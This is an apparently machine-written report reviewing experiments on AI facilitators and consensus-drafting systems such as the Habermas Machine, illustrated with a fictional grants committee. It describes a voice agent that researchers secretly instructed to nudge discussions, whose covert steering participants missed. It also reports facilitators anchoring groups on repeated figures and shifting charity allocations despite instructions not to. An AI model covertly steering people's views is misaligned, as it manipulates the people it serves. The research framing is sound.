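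Microsoft's Copilot assistant can also join Teams group chats, where it bases its answers on the data of whoever asks. Ana and Dora could ask the same question about last year's repairs and get different answers. Topedia's *Adding Copilot as a participant in Teams chats* (2026) reports that when an answer draws on material some members can't open, Copilot shows the answer privately to the person who asked, who decides whether to share it. This protects confidential files but lets that person withhold an inconvenient answer. Members without a paid licence can't ask Copilot questions in the chat.

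### How people want to control an AI's participation

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, compared three ways of including an AI in a video call. They recruited 18 pairs of people who already knew each other and gave them a voice agent called Lisa, whom the researchers had secretly instructed to nudge each discussion towards a particular position. Each pair tried all three arrangements:

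- Lisa sat at the table and could speak during pauses.
- Lisa sat at the edge of the screen and could raise a hand, but needed an invitation to speak.
- Lisa was available only in private rooms, where each person could consult her alone.

The second arrangement got the most first-place rankings, but it gave people less control than it seemed to. When they noticed the raised hand, they often invited Lisa in earlier than they had meant to. Most pairs then kept her in the discussion until the end, even when she annoyed them. Some pairs disagreed about whether to include her, and one person usually gave way to avoid friction.

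The private rooms gave people the most control but made the discussions more competitive. In one pair, a person asked Lisa how to win over their partner, while the partner asked her for an argument to "destroy their reasoning". People tended to report back only what supported their own view. They also missed Lisa's nudges, because she agreed with their ideas and then added her own agenda. When Lisa was in the shared space, people challenged her more openly. One participant noticed that Lisa was taking their side, worried that their partner felt crowded out, and began supporting the partner's ideas.

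The participants were pairs of friends and colleagues, and the agent was designed to influence them, so a committee of five with an honest assistant may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to keep arguments about the merits in the shared chat and to use private messages only to help members take part, such as by asking Emil whether he would like a turn.

People also differ in how active they want an AI to be. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on Koala, a group-chat agent, in which preferences varied with the person, the group and the task. Most found Koala helpful but disliked it when it dominated. *ChatMuse* (2026), which tested an assistant for face-to-face conversations, concludes that a fixed level of initiative may not suit every user or every stage of a conversation.

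It seems reasonable to let any member of the grants committee pause the assistant's comments for five minutes and to require a vote for a longer pause. If only Ana could pause the assistant, she could silence it whenever it helped her opponents.

### More facts but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues ran the largest live test of an AI facilitator, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers and ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which Myloria came first on every member's own fact sheet but Eldoron came first on the full set of 30 facts. Counting each good fact as 1 and each bad fact as −1, the full set gave Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0.

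The researchers randomly gave each group no help, a single message encouraging members to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as a facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions and saw none of the facts. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
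| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups in which the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, though their members didn't send more messages. The member who contributed least added 0.41 more new facts than in unassisted groups, while the member who contributed most added no more. The gain seems to have come mainly from people who would otherwise have added nothing.

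The AI's habit of calling on people by name probably helped. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. But the AI also differed from them in other ways, and the experiment didn't test the effect of calling on people separately.

Neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions. This may be because the AI got facts into the discussion but did little to help members weigh them. In 63% of the groups with an AI, the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron, yet only 23% chose it (second row of the table). In a statistical model of the groups' choices, Myloria's score counted for 86% more than Eldoron's when groups chose between the two, as one would expect if people held on to their first impressions.

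The experiment can't rule out a modest effect on decisions. The researchers chose the number of groups to detect a change in fact-sharing, and a rough calculation from the percentages puts the AI's effect on choosing Eldoron anywhere from 23 percentage points worse to about 6 points better than no help. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with a short set of instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how a professional would have done.

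Members rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but 0.38 points more distracting on a five-point scale. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans' messages. One member said being called on had reminded them to start sharing, while another felt "singled out".

Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting facts and reflecting on them. The grants committee's assistant could pause the discussion after ten minutes and ask each member to write down the best reason for repairing the roof now and the best reason for delaying before anyone states a preference. This approach addresses the step where the groups failed, but the experiment didn't test it.

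### A budget that moved while agreement stayed the same

The charity discussions that Parisi and colleagues ran had no right answer. In all, 879 people took part in two experiments, and $7,200 went to nine charities. Each group of three held three five-minute discussions under different conditions. Before and after each one, members privately chose how to split the money, and groups that agreed more closely had more say over where it went.

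The first experiment compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given a short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. One facilitator summarised views and pointed out common ground. The other looked for six specific problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and had a suggested response to each.

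In the second experiment, average agreement on a 100-point scale rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, by 8.5 with the summariser and by 7.1 with the problem-spotter. The differences weren't significant, but the groups had little room to improve because the median score after an unassisted discussion was already 100. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI would fail to help a badly divided committee.

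Although both prompts told the model not to suggest allocations, the Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotter than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities and two facilitators, making 18 comparisons. A strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.003, and both of these were below 0.001, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The result would be less certain if the test treated members of the same group as independent, because they influence each other.

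### How a repeated figure could steer a group

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the facilitators often restated splits that members had proposed. They suggest that restating an unusual proposal made it seem more legitimate or turned it into an anchor, a number that pulls people's later judgements towards it.

One of the published transcripts, from the first experiment, shows how this might happen. Three people, whom the software called Bear, Badger and Alligator, were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Bear wanted to give the orphans 20%. Alligator had given them nothing, but said, "I can definitely change". The facilitator repeated the 50/50/0 split in five messages over 86 seconds, first as Alligator's view, then as a proposal and finally as the group's decision. Alligator's offer to change did not come up again, and all three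 accepted the split. They all preferred the animal charities from the start, so they might have agreed on that split anyway, and the facilitator did once ask whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans.

In another transcript, the AI facilitator, GPT-5 mini, listed three possible splits before any member had named one. A member called Llama picked option B. Another, Swan, had wanted to give a rainforest charity 20% but then chose option C, which gave it 40%. The facilitator kept averaging the replies and asking members to accept the result, and time ran out before they agreed. The short prompt in the first experiment hadn't forbidden the model to suggest splits.

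In a simple model of repetition, a group's average figure is *m*, the assistant keeps repeating the figure *r*, and every member moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards it. The new average is *m* + *λ*(*r* − *m*). Suppose the members of the grants committee would spend £4,000, £5,000, £5,000, £6,000 and £15,000 on the roof this year, an average of £7,000. If the assistant repeats the £15,000 and each member moves a tenth of the way towards it, the average rises by £800. Repeating the £4,000 lowers it by £300, because £4,000 is closer to the average.

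An assistant that repeated the highest figure in half of such meetings and the lowest in the other half would therefore still raise spending by an average of £250. Even an even-handed assistant can steer a series of decisions if the unusual proposals are mostly on one side. If it repeated all five figures equally often, the effects on spending would cancel out.

In the model, the shifts would average out across 225 groups if unusual proposals were equally far above and below the average and facilitators repeated high and low ones equally often. Anchoring can therefore explain a lower average for the Global Fund for Women only if facilitators mostly repeated low figures for it. That might be because members' unusual proposals were low or because the AI chose low ones to repeat, and these causes would need different remedies. Researchers could test this explanation by forbidding randomly chosen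 facilitators to repeat numbers and checking whether the shifts shrink.

### Feeling included and taking part

People in the charity experiments generally preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In written comments, 90 of those who liked the summariser best and 106 of those who liked the problem-spotter best mentioned inclusion. But the measurements from the second experiment show little sign that the discussion became more inclusive.

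| Per discussion | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns by the three members together | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words by the three members together | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in members' turns (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Members took slightly fewer turns when an AI was present, and they shared those turns about as unequally as they did without one. They also didn't rate themselves as more heard right after the discussions. People cited a sense of inclusion when explaining why they preferred a facilitator, so they may have been describing the facilitator's manner more than their own experience of being heard. An AI that says "Thanks, Bear" and repeats Bear's point sounds inclusive even if the point changes nothing.

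The problem-spotter recorded uneven participation 277 times in 225 discussions and usually chose to invite the quiet member to speak, although it didn't send a message after every diagnosis. Perhaps five minutes is too short for an invitation to change much. The results may also differ from those of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment because silent members there had facts that nobody else had, while members of the charity groups all had the same information. If so, an invitation is most useful to a committee when somebody like Dora knows something the others don't.

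People's preferences are also a poor guide to how much an AI should say. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per discussion, while the three members together wrote 100. Gemini wrote 539 words and Claude Haiku 226. Participants liked Haiku least, even though they wrote the most when it facilitated. A committee that chooses its assistant by satisfaction survey could end up with one that does most of the talking.

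### A rulebook learned from real discussions

All the facilitators described so far followed prompts or triggers written by people. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own rules. They first recruited 432 people in 144 teams of three. Each team debated a policy, negotiated over an unequal division of money and tried to agree on a charity, helped by an AI that followed a different hand-written "expert" prompt for each task. The study collected 432 conversations, survey answers and a record of what each group achieved.

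The learning process began with an empty rulebook and didn't change the underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. It repeated these steps:

1. A model read a batch of conversations with their surveys and outcomes, and extracted lessons about what had helped or harmed the group.
2. An editing model used the lessons to add, change, merge or delete individual rules.
3. At selected moments in conversations set aside for checking, the facilitator chose what to do under the new rulebook and under the previous one. Each time, it had to decide whether to speak, write any message and name the rules it was following.
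4. A judge model compared the two choices without knowing which rulebook had produced them. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed reasonably well with human raters.
5. The system credited or blamed the rules behind each choice, removed those that kept doing harm, and turned the new rulebook's failures into lessons for the next round.

The learning models had no access to the expert prompts, so they couldn't copy them. The process produced 53 rules, which the researchers tested against the expert prompts at 736 moments in conversations it hadn't used. Counting ties as half a win, the judge preferred the rulebook's choice 61.4% of the time. The lead was larger where the expert facilitator had spoken (66.9%) than where it had stayed silent (56.0%).

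Many of the most successful rules are about when to keep quiet. Under these rules, the facilitator should stay silent during rapid exchanges, wait when one member has just asked another a question, and not recap an agreement the group has already reached. Under others, it should ask one person one focused question, and ask questions instead of offering number templates that might anchor the group. One set covers members who leave early, which the expert prompts did not cover. For the grants committee, such a rule would have the assistant check whether a deal still stands after Chidi has gone home.

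The researchers then tried the rulebook in live discussions with 462 new people in 154 groups, using the same three tasks.

| | Expert prompts | Learned rulebook | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI messages per discussion | 5.31 | 4.00 | No (p < 0.001) |
| AI words per discussion | 203 | 144 | No (p < 0.001) |
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | No (p < 0.001) |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | Borderline (p = 0.049) |
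| Felt heard (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.40 | Could be (p = 0.20) |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | Could be (p = 0.27) |
| Negotiations with a valid division of money | 84.6% | 76.8% | Could be (p = 0.11) |

The fall in friction is the clearest benefit to members. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of how comfortable and safe they felt, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of a fairer discussion. The similarity may be partly because the ratings were close to the top of the scale, where they have little room to differ.

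The comparison has a serious weakness, because Liu and colleagues tested the expert prompts and the rulebook in separate studies with different people. Participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other, so part of the difference may come from the participants themselves. For example, participants in the second study had lower expectations of AI facilitators before they began. Liu and colleagues adjusted the facilitator ratings for this, but acknowledge that this doesn't make the comparison randomised. There were also no groups without an AI, so the study can't show that the rulebook is better than having no AI.

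The paper's claim that the rulebook preserved task outcomes is generous. Agreement on a charity and valid negotiations both fell, and although each fall could be chance, the study can't rule out a real loss. The judge assessed one moment at a time, so it could reward silence at every turn even as a group drifted. The rulebook also sometimes accepted a quick agreement that, by the judge's assessment, the facilitator should have questioned. A committee that spends public money may prefer an assistant that questions more, even if that causes a little more friction.

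### Rules for the assistant

There is fairly good evidence that brevity reduces annoyance. Members complained about long or frequent messages in the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues and by Parisi and colleagues, and friction was lower in GUIDE when the AI said less. But none of these experiments varied only the length, and there is no evidence that short messages improve decisions. A limit of 40 words and one question per message is a matter of judgement. It would be sensible to put longer material, such as a table of costs, in a document beside the chat so that it doesn't push members' messages off the screen.

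There is randomised evidence that an AI can get more facts from the people who say least by often addressing members by name. The wording of the invitation is a matter of judgement. "Emil, do you know anything about the Friday club that isn't in the finance paper?" gives him something to answer, whereas "Emil, we haven't heard from you" draws attention to his silence. The question about the Friday club is a good one for Ana too. Since some people find public invitations uncomfortable, the assistant could first ask Emil privately whether he would like a turn, and accept "no". It should tell the committee that it sends such messages. It shouldn't report an invitation as proof of inclusion, because Emil may speak and still have no effect on the decision.

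The case for being careful with numbers is weaker, because it depends on an exploratory analysis, a few transcripts and an AI judge's preference for questions over number templates. But following the rule takes very little effort. Members can write down their figures before the discussion, and the assistant can then list them all once, with names and reasons, in random order. After that, it should repeat a figure only if somebody asks or the committee is about to vote on it. It shouldn't offer an average and ask people to accept it. If Dora says she could change her figure, the record should include that as well as the number.

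The evidence on timing supports waiting, especially while members are answering each other. How long to wait depends on how much harm a delay would do, which is again a matter of judgement. If Ben's claim about the roof is one remark among many, the assistant can hold the surveyor's finding until the conversation pauses and give Chidi the chance to raise it. If Ana is about to call a vote that depends on the claim, staying silent could lose the committee its roof, so the assistant should immediately take the few seconds needed to interrupt in the shared chat and name the report.

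## Drafting a statement for the whole group

After the discussion, somebody has to write a statement that the whole committee can accept. Whoever drafts this group statement chooses its opening sentence, the order of the reasons and the wording of any remaining disagreements. A clerk who writes a single draft makes most of these choices alone. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes many drafts and lets members choose among them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the UK.

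### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people spends about 15 minutes on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
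4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the top one becomes the group's initial statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system drafts and selects again, this time with the critiques as well. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the initial statement.

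The model in step 3 gives each draft a score *r* for each member. Tessler's team trained it on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers draft A to draft B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If Dora's two scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training an ordinary assistant uses one score for everybody, but here the same draft can score well for Ana and badly for Dora.

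*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the system. The researchers trained one model to write consensus statements and another to predict who would approve of them. People preferred the first model's statements to those of a model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by group members more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. A committee can run a similar test by removing Emil's opinion and generating the draft again. If the draft doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using that opinion.

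The 2022 system combined approval scores either by adding them up or by giving priority to the least satisfied member. The choice made no measurable difference to how people rated the statements. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so it doesn't have to compare how strongly Ana and Dora approve.

### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. These mediators were ordinary participants who received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, which could raise their base pay by about half. The comparison covered only first drafts, with no critiques. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members also agreed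 with them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the AI seems to draft quickly and competently, but the experiment can't show how it compares with an experienced committee clerk or a professional mediator.

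The critiques were useful. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the critiques, so the researchers ran a test with 245 new people. These people wrote critiques and then ranked revised statements, some of which the system had written without seeing the critiques. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher.

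Groups also became less divided. The researchers scored each group by the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one member changing sides can move the score by 40 points, so the average rise was about what would result if one member switched in one out of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

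A comparison group of 372 people rated each other's written opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. This shows that reading five opinions isn't enough to increase agreement. The paper's summary calls the exercise a direct exchange of views, but participants couldn't reply to each other, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine works better than a conversation. The AI may not be the main cause of the convergence, because an exploratory analysis found a similar change when the human mediator's statement had won.

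The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, had recruited them to match the UK population. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers went from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions left out the stages in which assembly members normally gather facts and hear from experts.

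### Work since 2024

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding use of similar methods, which took place outside the laboratory with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Over several rounds, the process combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements both sides support. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. The result is encouraging, but it does not replicate the British experiments, because the participants were already working for peace and there was no comparison group.

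Other researchers want to reduce the work for members. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives write opinions and rank statements on people's behalf, because people working with an AI mediator still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. This could help a consultation with thousands of participants, but a committee of five has little to gain and could lose sight of real disagreements. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had groups of models replay discussions that people had held about a logic puzzle, and the models made the human groups look more united than they had been.

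The same caution applies to the simulated election. It is a reasonable way to cut 16 drafts to four, but the members should rank those four themselves, as they did in the experiments. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up led by Tessler, suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Dora could then see that the model had ranked a draft high for her only because it mentioned young people.

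Most committees will use a general-purpose assistant with a prompt, and the experiments provide less evidence about that. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained system did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more modern model. Today's assistants write far better than either, but that doesn't guarantee they can predict well what Emil will accept.

### Whether drafts keep minority views

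Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of the minority by placing every text on a line between "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree" with the proposal under discussion. They then modelled the position of each group statement as

*w* × (minority's position) + (1 − *w*) × (majority's position).

If the majority's position is 0 and the minority's is 10, a weight *w* of 0.29 puts the statement at 2.9. The initial statements had an average weight of 0.29, and minorities made up an average of 29% of their groups, so on average the first drafts weighted minorities in proportion to their size. The average weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the first drafts leaned towards the majority and drew more objections from the minority, which the revisions took into account.

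Members' own views, by contrast, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Influencing the text is therefore different from persuading members.

The measure also doesn't capture whose question a draft answers, which matters to the grants committee. A line from "repair" to "don't repair" can show whether a draft is halfway between Ana's position and Dora's, but a draft could give Dora's position its full weight and still present the whole matter as a problem about the deficit.

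Tests of ordinary summaries are less reassuring. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* scored how well summaries covered people's opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from self-described minorities scored lower than other opinions, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these also scored lower for most models, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When they picked opinions at random, the gap almost disappeared.

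The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. People who felt outnumbered often held common views but expressed them hesitantly ("I'm not sure"), while people with unusual arguments often didn't realise the arguments were unusual. On the grants committee, Emil might belong to the first kind and Dora to the second. An assistant that looks only for rare arguments would miss Emil's doubts.

These findings contradict the Habermas Machine's results less directly than they seem to. The summaries drew on opinions from far larger groups, and nobody had a chance to object to them. An automated judge rated how well they covered each person's opinion, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. The Habermas Machine worked with five opinions, and its study measured which side a text leaned towards. The difference in results is consistent with the idea that critiques protect minorities, though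 no experiment here has compared the two methods on the same opinions. Relying on a one-step summary would be unwise even in a small group.

An average also does little to help a minority that a particular draft leaves out. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a claim of common ground needs a guarantee of minority influence that holds in every discussion, and questions whether four sampled statements are enough to provide it. Another option is to use participants' own statements unchanged. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) studies rules for picking a small set of these statements so that large enough groups each get some representation. The grants committee has only five members, so it can attach all five opinions to its statement, and readers can check the draft against them.

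### One round on the youth centre

Suppose a patch for the youth centre's roof costs £5,000 and should last the winter, while a full repair costs £15,000. Each member writes an opinion. Ana wants a balanced budget this year, and Ben thinks the repair can wait. Chidi worries about what a failed roof would cost. Dora wants to keep the Friday club open, and Emil suggests moving it. The assistant writes its candidates, and this one comes out on top:

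> To close this year's deficit, the committee will patch the youth centre roof for £5,000 and postpone the full repair. It will try to limit the effect on young people.

This is a sensible compromise on the roof. Patching was the option all five members could tolerate when they rated the choices earlier. But the opening words present Ana's reason as the committee's. The statement also reduces Dora's question to an afterthought and omits Emil's idea.

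Dora's critique reads: "I can live with the patch. I can't sign 'to close this year's deficit', because that isn't why I'd accept it. The draft also doesn't say what happens to the Friday club if the roof leaks anyway." Ana writes a critique too. She would pay for another room if necessary, but she won't make an open-ended promise. The assistant revises the statement:

> The committee will patch the youth centre roof for £5,000 before winter. If a leak closes the building, the committee will pay up to £1,000 for another room for the Friday club. It will decide on the full repair in March. Members disagree about what should come first if money runs short. Ana and Ben would balance this year's budget. Dora and Emil would keep the club open even if the deficit grew. Chidi is mainly concerned that a long delay will make the repair more expensive.

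The revision moves "to close this year's deficit" out of the decision and into the reasons of the members who hold it. It also turns Emil's idea into a commitment with a price. Ana and Dora can both sign the second paragraph because it describes their dispute accurately without trying to reconcile them. All five members confirm the text before the assistant reports agreement, as the draft mandate requires.

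A weak revision would have kept the opening and just added a phrase such as "while recognising the great importance of youth services". Dora should send a revision back if her critique changed neither what the committee will do nor how the text describes the choice.

### Criticisms of AI-written consensus

Many critics start from the fact that members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for the computing magazine CACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation is a social process, and that people learn what others value through the friction that the system avoids. Sætra also points out that the experiments didn't measure whether members came to trust or respect each other. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes a similar objection to a design in which people only supply and rate opinions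 in private.

Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose the benefits of meeting in person, including the chance to build relationships. In return, nobody can interrupt Dora, and Emil doesn't have to disagree with the chair to her face. A committee can get both sets of benefits by talking first, writing opinions and critiques privately, and then discussing the revised draft together. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a similar combination in an experiment that randomly assigns people to reflect on a policy with an AI, reflect alone or watch an unrelated video. Participants then discuss the policy directly in groups of three that include at least one supporter and one opponent. Some direct discussion seems essential for colleagues who have to work together next month.

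A deeper objection is that the system treats agreement as the aim before anyone has spoken. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that some values really conflict, so a system that optimises for consensus will underweight dissent and hide the politics involved. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the philosopher Volpe's further argument that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus.

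The prediction about dissent doesn't fit the measurements very well, since the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. A group statement also doesn't have to express a single view. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the same system describe areas of disagreement, as the youth centre revision does. But Wichers is right that the participants didn't choose the questions. The researchers generated them with a language model and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. For a committee, that would be like letting the assistant write the agenda, so there is good reason for members to write down their own questions first.

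Agreement with a text is also weaker than agreement on an action. In the British experiments, endorsing a statement had no consequences for participants. People said their view hadn't changed in 60.3% of the discussions, yet in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The AI may have put their view better than they had, or the statement may just have been broad enough to fit. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground is meant to inform later proposals, and they don't present it as a decision. The grants committee has to decide, so its text should specify who will do what, by when and at what cost, and members should vote on the action separately from the wording.

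Smooth wording can hide a conflict until the text has to be applied. In 1995, Quebec's referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and it was unclear what a "yes" would have authorised. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use that example and propose measuring ambiguity by asking several people whether a text permits a particular case. In a simplified form of their measure, if a share *p* of the readers say that it does, the disagreement on that case is

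4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when they are evenly split. The score for the whole text is the average over several cases.

The committee can try this on its own drafts. Suppose a leak closes the youth centre for six weeks, and each member is asked whether the draft allows the committee to do nothing for the Friday club. For the first draft, Ana, Ben and Chidi say yes and Dora and Emil say no, so *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.96. For the revision, all five say no, so the score is 0. The phrase "seek to limit the effect" had hidden a disagreement that would have come out in January.

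Vagueness doesn't seem to explain the Habermas Machine's popularity. Dong and colleagues applied their measure of ambiguity to its statements on eight topics, looking only at groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent. The more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed barely changed. The evidence is limited because it is correlational and language models stood in for human readers. On a separate set of 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated moderately (0.48) with scores from real people. Models that rated each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse. A committee should therefore ask its assistant for three awkward cases and have the members answer them, rather than ask whether the draft is clear.

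A plainer weakness is that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement, and they suggest making the system one part of a larger process that includes expert evidence. The grants committee would then check the surveyor's report and the cost of the patch before anyone writes an opinion. Otherwise, if all five members wrongly believe that a patch will last ten years, the system could produce a clear, popular statement that is wrong. The assistant should also mark any factual claim in the draft that rests only on what a member said.

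Sætra also worries that people will treat a machine's draft as neutral and stop examining it. Some evidence suggests the opposite reaction. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. But they didn't see any AI-written drafts, and people who avoid an AI at first could still defer to it once they are tired and the draft looks finished. Participants in the experiments did write critiques that improved the statements, though the procedure required them to write critiques.

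*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that endorsement isn't enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. The assistant could support this by linking every sentence of the draft to the opinions behind it. The group would then see that "to close this year's deficit" comes only from Ana's opinion. Requiring a critique from everyone, including those who like the draft, makes it harder to approve a text without reading it.

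### When the committee needs two texts

One statement with a paragraph on the remaining disagreement works as long as every member accepts the action and the description of the dispute, but sometimes they don't. Suppose Dora and Emil think patching is a waste of £5,000 because the surveyor expects the roof to fail anyway. A statement that the committee will patch the roof wouldn't express their view, however it was worded. The assistant could find a sentence that all five members would sign, such as "the committee will take proportionate steps to protect the building", but they would sign it only because each side read it differently.

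| What members accept | What to write |
|---|---|
| The action and the description of any remaining dispute | One statement |
| The action, but for reasons that conflict | One decision, followed by each side's reasons |
| The wording, but with different answers on a likely case | Nothing final until the committee has settled that case or voted on it |
| Neither the action nor a shared account of the choice | A majority text and a minority text |

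The committee had no shared reason to give in its letter refusing the scouts. The format in the second row, one decision with separate reasons, would solve this problem by telling the scouts what each member thought was wrong with their application.

A minority text is also the better choice when members disagree about what the question is. If Ana insists that the matter is about the deficit and Dora can't accept any statement that begins there, the majority will choose how a single text opens. With two texts, each side can open with its own question. The majority text should still state the committee's decision, the vote count, and the existence of a minority text, so that nobody can present the decision as unanimous.

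Separate texts take longer to write, and they may fix people in positions they would otherwise have given up. If Dora knows from the start that she can publish her own version, she has less reason to look for terms Ana could accept, and Ana has less reason to accommodate her. So it seems best to try for one statement first, with at least one round of critiques, and to split the text if a member still says it misstates their view or commits them to something they oppose. The majority shouldn't be able to refuse the split, because the members who need it are the ones the majority leaves out. A member who only dislikes the style can ask for an edit instead.

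## Choosing between drafts when members rank them differently

An assistant can write a second draft as quickly as the first, so a committee may end up with several usable drafts and no agreement on which to adopt. Suppose the grants committee moves on from the roof to the youth centre's running costs. Under Draft 1, the centre closes on Fridays, which saves the most money but ends the Friday club. Under Draft 2, it stays open on Fridays and closes on two weekday mornings. Each member privately rates both drafts from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (ideal).

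| | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Draft 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

To pick a draft, the committee needs a social choice rule, a method for turning members' rankings or ratings into a group choice. Reasonable rules pick different drafts in this case.

### Four rules and two winners

Write uᵢ(d) for the rating that member *i* gives draft *d*, and n(d, e) for the number of members who rate *d* above *e*.

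| Rule | Winning draft | Draft 1 | Draft 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Largest u₁(d) + u₂(d) + … + u₅(d) | **23** | 22 |
| Highest minimum | Largest min of u₁(d), …, u₅(d) | 1 | **4** |
| Highest product | Largest u₁(d) × u₂(d) × … × u₅(d) | 343 | **1,600** |
| Pairwise majority | n(d, e) > n(e, d) for every other draft *e* | **3 members** | 2 members |

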